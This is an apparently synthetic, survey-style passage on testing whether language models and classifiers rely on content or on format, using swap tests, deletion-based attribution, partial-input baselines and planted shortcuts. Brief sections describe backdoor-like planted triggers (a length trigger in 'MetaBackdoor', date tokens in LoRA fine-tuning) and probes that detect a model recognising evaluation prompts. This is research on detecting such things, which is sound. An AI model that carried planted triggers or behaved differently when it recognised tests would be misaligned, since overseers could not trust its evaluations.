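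A model that ignores content completely has a content effect of zero for every pair of texts, so a single pair with a clearly nonzero effect refutes total neglect. Supporting total neglect takes many pairs, and one should average the absolute sizes of their effects, because effects in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. The test is weaker against selective neglect, where the model ignores only some of the content. Two reviews may differ both in their verdict and in whether they mention Spielberg, and the output could follow either difference. Small edits that change only the verdict avoid this problem.

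### What an interaction means

The effect of the content may depend on the template. The interaction measures by how much:

$$I = \big[F(A,+) - F(A,-)\big] - \big[F(B,+) - F(B,-)\big]$$

The interaction is zero in the example. If the logits under template B were 0.1 and −0.1, the content effect would be 3.8 under A and 0.2 under B, giving an interaction of 3.6. The average content effect of 2.0 would describe neither template, because the output would depend strongly on the review under A and only slightly under B.

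*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), which measured the average length of answers from five language models, provides a real example with a large interaction.

| | English answer | Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 words | 203.8 words |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 words | 344.6 words |

Switching the prompt from Norwegian to English adds 160 words to English answers and removes 141 from Norwegian ones. Averaging over both kinds of answer hides these effects because the net change is an increase of only 9 words. Anyone who runs a swap test should therefore report all four cells.

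Accuracy measures how well the answers track the content, so a template that raises accuracy has helped the model use that content. *Think in Sentences* (2026) tested different delimiters between the sentences of a prompt. Only clearly artificial ones, such as "####", improved on the ordinary text in every task. Models can therefore be sensitive to structural tokens because those tokens help them use the content.

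A large content effect is also not always desirable. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), language models had to count the items in a list, and their accuracy varied with the kind of item. Telling them which separator the list used made no difference. The models should have relied on the list's structure, but its content interfered.

### Choosing realistic swaps

Both templates should be ones the model could encounter in use, and the content should fit both. The edits should change nothing else, including length and tone. An edit can easily change too much, as in Singh and Chaudhary's rewritten prompts, which changed format, names and setting together.

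Devbunova took more care in her study of probes for evaluation awareness. She sorted real user requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and had a model rewrite in benchmark format only those that suited it. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the user requests, so she sampled requests to match the benchmark's distribution of lengths. The model sometimes filled in the "Answer:" field when rewriting. Removing these answers raised the share of rewritten requests that her probe labelled as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had hidden much of the format effect.

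The table gives the percentage of prompts that each of two probes labelled as tests.

| Training data for the probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, benchmark format | Real use, casual format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format predicts the label | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Format does not predict the label | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

For the first probe, the average effect of format is about 97 points and the effect of context is about 2. For the second, format has an effect of about 3 points and context about 96. Both probes read the same hidden states in the same model, so a swap test on a probe can't show what the model itself relies on. The comparison also favours the second probe, which was trained on all four kinds of prompt. Its casual test prompts came from a separate dataset of dialogues and were shorter than the rest, so it may have learned to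 recognise that dataset.

### Keeping the sentence pattern and changing the words

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) replaced words in a question while keeping its sentence pattern, which they define as its sequence of parts of speech. They found that a model could answer "France" not only to "Where is Paris located?", where it is correct, but also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which makes no sense.

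For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on pairs of names, such as a place and its country, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. They then changed the words, the pattern or both. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model gave the right second name.

| Words in the sentence | Pattern from the same area | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms of the original | 0.91 | 0.43 |
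| Antonyms of the original | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Changing the pattern lowers accuracy by 0.48 with synonyms and 0.41 with antonyms, while replacing synonyms with antonyms barely changes it. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. But accuracy falls to 0.22 when random words fill the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough. The first name also stays in every version, so the model always needs some content to answer. This is good evidence that the model selectively neglects content, but the patterns tested are made of words rather than structural tokens.

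Their results for models they did not train are harder to interpret. They classed a template as "in-domain" for a given input if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording. GPT-4o's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of tweets was 0.69 with synonyms of in-domain templates and 0.36 with synonyms of "cross-domain" ones. Synonyms tend to fail where the original wording failed, so part of this drop comes from how the templates were sorted.

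### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many researchers test attribution scores by deleting tokens instead of swapping them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define the two standard measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the input $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation marks as important. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

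where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those tokens. Comprehensiveness is high if deleting the marked tokens lowers the probability a lot. Sufficiency is low if the marked tokens alone keep the probability up, so a low score is the good result. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results.

They also report both measures for random scores, which are needed as a baseline. On film reviews, the attribution method LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. On an inference task, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, which was worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

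To test whether a model ignores content, one can let $r$ be the structural tokens. If the model does ignore content, the structure alone produces the same output as the full text, so the structure's sufficiency is zero on every input. A low value on one input is weak evidence, however. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a favourable review and 0.90 when the review is blank. The structure's sufficiency is 0.05, even if the classifier uses every word. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for an unfavourable review but 0.10 for the blank one, the sufficiency is 0.85, which shows that the output does depend on content.

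### The deletion problem

Deleting tokens creates inputs unlike any that the model was trained on, so the drop in probability reflects both the lost information and the effect of unfamiliar text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* with a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with [MASK] and compares the outputs. But [MASK] never occurred in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it, and therefore the explanation, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

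One study compared five ways of removing the same randomly chosen tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa. Blocking attention to the tokens and replacing them with [MASK] did the least damage. On film reviews, setting the tokens' embeddings to zero in BERT lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using [MASK]. Because the tokens were the same, the difference came from the method of removal.

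Their remedy is to also train on copies of the texts with most tokens removed. Models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens, but lost 0.7 points on average on complete texts. Explanation scores also changed a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Much of the original score may therefore have come from the models' unfamiliarity with texts that have missing tokens.

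The problem persists in newer models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. When attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model were used to choose the tokens on an inference task, the chosen tokens beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than chance.

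With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random. Most of these used gradients, which tended to favour function words at the start of the sentence over the words that mattered. A reader of those gradient scores could easily have concluded that the models ignored content.

Some researchers zero only part of each token's embedding, in proportion to its attribution score, instead of deleting the whole token. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes this method. The amount of information removed then depends on how each attribution method spreads its scores, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

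Deleting a passage can also make a model seem to ignore content when it doesn't. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the answer may stay the same because the model learned the same fact in training. Replacing the passage with one that supports a different answer is a better test, because the model can't get the new answer from what it learned in training.

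### Deleting structural tokens

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation and common function words from benchmark questions, and in a second test had GPT-4o delete only those it judged safe to remove. On a long-context task, the selective deletion hurt Qwen2.5 1.5B more than the complete one, although one would expect it to do less harm. Accuracy fell from 36.6% to 30.8% with selective deletion and to 32.2% with complete deletion. Llama 3 8B showed the expected pattern, with 36.0% accuracy after selective deletion and 30.7% after complete deletion. It is hard to say what such drops measure, particularly because GPT-4o may have made other changes to texts of several thousand tokens.

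Special tokens are a harder case. People do write sentences without commas, but BERT never saw a training input without [CLS] and [SEP]. Removing one of them can also change several things at once:

- An idle head's weight moves to other tokens, which can disrupt the hidden states, as happens when some small models lose their BOS token.
- Any content that earlier layers stored at that position disappears.
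- Later tokens move forward by one position.
- In a task with two sentences, the model may no longer know where the first one ends.

If the token is [CLS], a BERT classifier also loses the position from which it reads its answer. Any of these causes could produce a large drop in accuracy, even in a model that uses the text.

One can replace an ordinary delimiter such as "(A)" with "1." without changing the question, but a special token that occurs in every input has no realistic substitute, so the two-by-two table has only one column. That column is enough to test whether the model ignores content entirely, which only requires changing the content while keeping the token in place. Basu and Chakraborty's reference input similarly keeps the instruction template, or [CLS] in models like BERT, and leaves the content empty, which shows what the model would output from the structure alone.

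### Partial-input tests in natural language inference

Researchers had a similar argument about models that compare two sentences. In natural language inference, the task behind MNLI, a model labels whether a first sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In 2018, Poliak and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large dataset based on image captions, it beat always choosing the most common label by 35 points, because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. Many researchers suspected that models trained on such data never learned to use the premise.

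Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with edited examples. They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on full premise-hypothesis pairs, which reached 91%. They then picked examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple model based on short word sequences had got right, since these probably contained clues. For each example, they rewrote the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

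One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicts this because she is walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises. The table shows the full model's accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI examples, 50 for each change of label.

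| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

Srikanth and Rudinger edited another 300 examples from a related task, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Accuracy on these examples was 75% and 76% for the two directions. The simple word-sequence model scored only 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on these, so the edits had not introduced easy new clues.

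They conclude that a strong hypothesis-only result is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but not proof that it does. The evidence against total neglect is convincing, but the model may still partly neglect the premise. Its average accuracy over the six SNLI cells is 73%, well below its usual 91%, and in one cell it got most answers wrong. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) also found signs of reliance on the hypothesis. When the premises were uninformative, RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on hypotheses with known clues than on those without.

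### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Editing premises by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The premise and hypothesis are then usually unrelated, so the correct label is "neutral". Among the cases where a model had first given another label, they measured how often its answer changed, and they call this share the model's attentiveness.

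On RTE, the ten fine-tuned models that beat chance at the task scored between 97% and 100%. On MNLI, 12 models scored from 46.9% to 81.8%. The lowest-scoring model, a version of T5, kept more than half of its answers when the premise became irrelevant, which is strong evidence of partial neglect. Clues in the data did not reliably predict such neglect. Part of the input also predicts the answer well in the reading-comprehension set SQuAD 2.0, but models trained on it were at least 97.6% attentive.

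GPT-3's attentiveness score on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no solved examples in the prompt to 62.0% with three for each label. Its accuracy rose, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the drop. For T5-large, adding randomly paired sentences to the training data raised attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% and left accuracy at 89.3%.

Random swaps have weaknesses too. Unrelated sentences share few words, so a model that only checks for shared words would appear to follow the content closely. The method also failed on SNLI, where only 70% of 50 random pairs were neutral. Many captions describe a man or a woman, and annotators assume that both sentences refer to the same person, so a random premise can contradict the hypothesis.

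### Answering without the question

These tests are still relevant for newer data and models. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that inference datasets written by language models contain giveaway words too. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models the options of multiple-choice questions without the questions, and all of them did better than chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions.

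Giving a model lettered options with no question doesn't test reliance on format alone, because the options contain content. Balepur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that some had guessed the missing question and answered it. In the ARC cases where a model tried this, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. The reasoning may not fully reflect how the models decided, although it passed three standard checks.

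Other successes relied on shallower reasoning. Given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The question was which option could best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

The models were told to use any strategy necessary, so the results show what they can do without a question but not how they answer when they have one. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was much higher with the question present, so the models were using it. On a harder set of graduate-level questions, a few models that answered without reasoning did about as well without the question as with it. For those models, a test that swaps the questions while keeping the options fixed would be worth running.

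### From attribution mass to an intervention in *TAME*

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez go all the way from an attribution score to an intervention. *TAME* scores tokens in the training responses by how much fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised their log-probability, rather than attributing a model's output to its prompt. The tokens of interest are words of unwarranted certainty, which Masud and Parvez call "register" tokens, rather than structural tokens.

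The first step was to compare the register tokens' share of the mass with their share of the corpus, which gave an enrichment of 2.4 in Llama and 2.6 in Qwen.

Second, to control for rarity, they divided the tokens into five equal groups by how well the original model predicted them, and computed the enrichment of register tokens within each group.

| Model | Most predictable | Second | Third | Fourth | Least predictable |
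|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

In Llama, register tokens are overrepresented in every group, though barely in the second. In Qwen, much of the original enrichment of 2.6 disappears. Subtracting each response's average score removes changes shared by all its tokens and lowers the median enrichment further, to 1.49 in Llama and 0.77 in Qwen.

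The third step was the masking experiment. Leaving the 40% of tokens with the highest scores out of the training loss nearly eliminated harmful answers in the small Llama model. The result was similar in a small Qwen model, where 4.5% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.4% after masking random tokens and 0.1% after masking the highest-scoring ones.

The last step tests the scores but not the register explanation. The masked 40% included many kinds of token besides register tokens, and masking worked equally well in Qwen, where the register pattern had mostly failed the rarity control. Testing the explanation would require masking only the register tokens and comparing the result with masking an equal number of equally predictable words. Masud and Parvez also ran each condition only once and judged the models on eight questions.

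The same sequence of tests would work for the brackets in a multiple-choice prompt. One would first compare the brackets' attribution mass with their share of the tokens, then with the mass of content tokens at similar positions. One would then intervene by replacing the brackets with another familiar delimiter and, separately, by changing the question so that a different option is correct.

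## Whether attribution finds shortcuts that are known to be present

Edits can show whether a model relies on a cue, so researchers also use them to check attribution methods. They plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm from the model's answers that it learned the shortcut, and see how highly each method ranks the planted tokens. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls such a model a grey box, because researchers know one cue it uses but not how the rest of it works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy and reporting checklist, describes these tests as important because people's judgements about which words matter can't show what a model relies on.

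### Planting a marker and confirming its effect

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether attribution finds known shortcuts in BERT and an LSTM. They used short film reviews (SST-2), reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not.

1. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, such as #0 and #1.
2. They copied some of the texts, inserted a token at a random position and set the label to match it, whatever the text said. These copies made each dataset 20% larger.
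3. They trained one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. They tested both models on new texts that all contained the shortcut.
5. They ranked the tokens in these texts with each attribution method.

The models trained on the enlarged datasets labelled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly, and those trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly. Because the planted label contradicted the text about half the time, the first group must have followed the marker and ignored the content almost completely. Yet on the ordinary test sets, which had no markers, the same models lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average. A model can therefore ignore content on one kind of input and still use it well on another.

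Two harder shortcuts involved a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" version, #0 or #1 determined the label only if a third token was also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both #0 and #1 were present and the label depended on which came first. To measure success, Bastings and colleagues used precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method put at the top of its ranking. For a shortcut of $k$ tokens,

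$$\text{precision} = \text{average over texts of } \frac{\text{number of planted tokens in the top } k}{k}$$

The table averages their results over the three datasets. For the LSTM, which has no [MASK] token, the fourth row uses the embedding for unknown words.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
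|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IG, [MASK] baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

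For BERT, ranking tokens by the length of the gradient found nearly every planted token. IG did much worse, although Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to correct the gradient's faults. With the zero baseline, which Singh and Chaudhary also used for Phi-3, IG ranked the single marker that determined the label first in only 29% of the SST-2 texts, 41% of the Wikipedia comments and 59% of the IMDB reviews. Bastings and colleagues don't report whether the tokens ranked first in the other texts were separators, punctuation or words.

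For BERT, IG with a zero baseline and gradient × input have the same precision to two decimal places on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Bastings and colleagues take this to mean that the extra steps along the path make no difference. Such close agreement is surprising for a nonlinear network, and the LSTM results don't show it, so an error in the code is also possible.

The ranking of the methods almost reverses for the LSTM, so success on one architecture is weak evidence of success on another. Precision also depends on small choices in how the attributions are computed. Averaging the coordinates of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative coordinates cancel. Using IG with a [MASK] baseline to explain the probability instead of the logit lowered precision on the single marker in Wikipedia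 comments from 0.69 to 0.28.

A precision near 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method finds one token and misses the other. In the Wikipedia comments, someone ranking tokens by the length of the LSTM's gradient would have had to go through 26 tokens, on average, to find both tokens of the "token in context" shortcut. They would probably have seen one of them near the top without the other, which the shortcut needs to work.

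Like format markers, the planted tokens have no subject matter, so these results show that a high score on such a token can be correct. But the planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, and the models learned about them only in this training. BERT has seen full stops and [SEP] in vast numbers of texts, so attribution methods may treat those tokens differently. Every test text also contained the shortcut, so the experiment can't show how often a method gives a high score to a conspicuous token that the model does not rely on.

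### False alarms in image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, included models without the shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. They then added the cue to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the predictions moved to the class trained with the cue, and as normal if no cue moved 10% or more of them to any class.

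They compared attribution maps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the results for IG and the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model with tag present, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
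| Normal model with tag present, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both with tag absent | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the dog photographs, IG's map resembled the tag almost as closely for the model that did not rely on the tag as for the one that did, so the map alone would have been very weak evidence of a shortcut. Separators might cause similar false alarms in text, since they are also distinctive and occur in many inputs. But visual similarity differs from attribution mass, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test language models.

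### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

The last row of the table represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution would not alert this person. Their numbers support a narrower claim, because a similarity of 0.35 is weak by their own standard, so the two models' maps did differ. But someone with only one model would have no second map for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the picture.

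Confirming a suspected shortcut is easier. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the cue and computing the attribution for the class that the cue is supposed to favour. To test a suspicion about lettered options, one would compute the attribution for the "Evaluation" logit on prompts that have them. Even with this approach, none of the attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested reliably detected reliance on the blurred background. The methods can also contradict one another. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT classifier classifies a film review that mentions Eastwood. The name has the highest score by the length of the gradient, the lowest by gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one by IG. Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not tell from these scores which method was right.

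Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the model with the shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3, the midpoint of the scale, among those who also saw maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only among people who had received a warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures reliance on concepts that the user names in advance.

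*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. A related approach compares many maps instead of inspecting them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models over a whole dataset. A similar test could compare the structural mass of two text classifiers, which would help to separate the effects of the model from those of the attribution method.

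Researchers can also look for unsuspected shortcuts without attribution. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in the training data, each with a line of code that checks for it. They kept patterns that predicted a label, then edited texts to remove each pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they counted the pattern as a shortcut.

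On MNLI, the edits confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were strongly associated with one label, but neither model relied on this pattern. In two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 word patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. Their edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large. The method also misses shortcuts that a line of code can't express.

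*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by using attribution to choose which words to edit, much like the procedures for finding candidate shortcut tokens.

### Actor names as shortcuts

The markers that Bastings and colleagues planted were an extreme case because they always determined the label. A single token can have a similar effect in a large language model. *LoRA Users Beware* (Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues, 2025) studied this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. According to its project page, a model trained with a date token tied to one class assigned 24,686 of 25,000 texts to that class, and training with a date token tied to the other class led to 24,488 texts being assigned to that other class.

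Eshuijs and colleagues wanted weaker and more natural shortcuts, so they used actors' names in IMDB reviews. They picked one "Good" actor, who appeared only in positive training reviews, and one "Bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They shortened each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 of these shortened reviews. They then tested the model on about 10,000 reviews, each with the original actor, the Good actor and the Bad actor in turn. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over four models, when 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name.

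| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the actor contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. The models still used the rest of the text to some extent, since they labelled 54.3% of positive reviews with the Bad actor as positive, against 12.6% of negative ones. With planted names in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassified nearly every review in which the actor and the verdict disagreed. Accuracy on contradictory reviews fell by 4 points even when each name appeared in just 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time.

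To find out how the name affected the answer, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the Bad actor with a neutral name of the same length and gender. They copied hidden values from one run to the other, one component at a time. A few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in layer 11, had the largest direct effect. These heads attended to the name and moved information about the label to the last position. Most of that information came from feed-forward networks at the name's position, particularly the one in the first layer.

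Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision. The heads are in late layers, but they read a hidden state from early in the text. GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, so if the hidden state at an actor's name already points towards "negative", the model has computed part of its classification without using the rest of the review.

They tested this account by giving the model positive reviews with a neutral name and copying in only the values that these components produced for the Bad actor. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 points when the Bad actor's name was in the text, so the components explain a little over half of the effect on positive reviews. On negative reviews, where the Bad actor's name raises accuracy, they explain 11.4 points of the 16.6-point gain.

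### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into a new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the set $H$ of heads whose output at the last position $n$ clearly favours one label. The score of position $i$ is then

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{h \in H} a^{(h)}_{n,i}\,\big(x_i W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}\big)\cdot(u_A - u_B)$$

where $x_i$ is the hidden state that the head reads, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors that turn a hidden state into logits for the two labels. Suppose that a head gives half of its weight to a name whose vector moves the difference between the logits by 4, and half to the first token, whose vector moves it by 0.02. The name scores 2 and the first token only 0.01. Unlike raw attention weights, HTA can therefore discount an attention sink.

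They compared HTA with IG and LIME on 1,000 positive reviews, using each review once with the Bad actor's name and once with a random name. A good method should give the Bad actor's name clearly higher scores. HTA and LIME separated the names about equally well, and both did better than IG. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

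This comparison tests whether attribution can confirm a known shortcut, because Eshuijs and colleagues already knew which words were names and looked only at their scores. It also favours HTA, which they designed after studying how the same kind of model processes the same kind of shortcut.

Switching off the selected heads reduced the average drop in accuracy on contradictory reviews from 30 points to 6. On reviews with the original actors, accuracy changed by less than one point, so other parts of the model could still classify them. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, which may put "bird" at the end of a sentence about an animal that cannot fly. The negation does affect their logits, and disabling some attention modules largely restores the expected preference.

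Eshuijs and colleagues also looked at reviews without planted names. In one that ended with the rating "4/10", "10" scored highest under HTA, "vampire" under LIME, and "annoy" under IG. Ratings are a known shortcut in IMDB, so HTA may have found a real one. In another review, which blames the director for a "terrible flick", "terrible" scored highest under LIME and "director" under HTA. The word "director" expresses no opinion, but its hidden state can contain information about the blame from earlier in the sentence.

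HTA scores hidden states, so it can't easily distinguish a shortcut token from a token that has gathered content. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model that reads a sentence properly may store its verdict at the final full stop, which would get a misleadingly high score. The actor names could cause the opposite error. They are content tokens, so a faithful method would give them most of the attribution and give little to punctuation or template markers. Someone who looked only at attribution to structural tokens might conclude that the models were reading the reviews, even those that followed the name nearly every time.

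### A dependence on length

A shortcut can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) applied IG to two classifiers with planted shortcuts. One relied on a particular word, and IG concentrated its scores on that word. The other changed its answer when the input passed a certain length, and IG gave higher scores to ordinary words around and after the point where the text crossed that length.

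Those words mattered because of their position, and other words in the same places could have had the same effect. Interpreting them by their meaning would wrongly suggest that the classifier had responded to the topic of the text. The attribution mass on structural tokens could also be low even though the classifier was largely ignoring the text's content.

IG is badly suited to finding shortcuts based on text length. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on the number of tokens, $F(x) = g(n)$. IG's baseline has as many tokens as the text, so the output doesn't change along the path between them and every token scores zero. A real classifier's output also depends somewhat on the embeddings, so the scores are not all zero, but they can still miss most of the effect of length.

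Wen and colleagues treated the attribution maps as a qualitative aid that could not establish a cause, and used them only to motivate controlled tests. They kept the words the same and either changed only the position information or added padding that the model could not attend to. The tests showed that the classifier responded to the distances between the tokens it attended to.

### How often structural mass would mislead

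None of these studies measured structural mass in models with and without a structural shortcut, so they can't give a general error rate. They do give some idea of the two kinds of error.

A test that looks for high structural mass would miss a shortcut whenever the cue lies in other tokens. With a faithful attribution method, it would always miss the actor names and could easily miss length. The patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava describe on MNLI involve shared words, negation and the length of the second sentence, none of which is a structural token. By contrast, many of the patterns they found in RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, were list items, formatting markers or length. They had no model to test on these data, so the patterns show only that format can predict the label there. How often low structural mass wrongly suggests that there is no shortcut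 therefore depends heavily on the task.

There is less evidence about high structural mass in models without a structural shortcut. When BERT relied on a single planted marker, IG with a zero baseline ranked another token first in 41% to 71% of the texts, depending on the dataset. A separator or punctuation mark wrongly ranked first in at most that share of texts, since many of these top-ranked tokens may have been words. For the length of the gradient, the same limit is about 1%. Neither limit applies to models without a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms in such models, but only tested images.

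A method that detects every real shortcut can still produce mostly false positives. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers rely on a structural shortcut, and structural mass is high in all 10 but also in 36 of the other 90. Only 10 of the 46 classifiers with high structural mass, or 22%, would have the shortcut. To measure the actual rates, researchers could train some models on data in which a familiar punctuation mark predicts the label and others on data in which it does not, use edits to confirm that only the first group relies on the mark, and compare structural mass between the groups.
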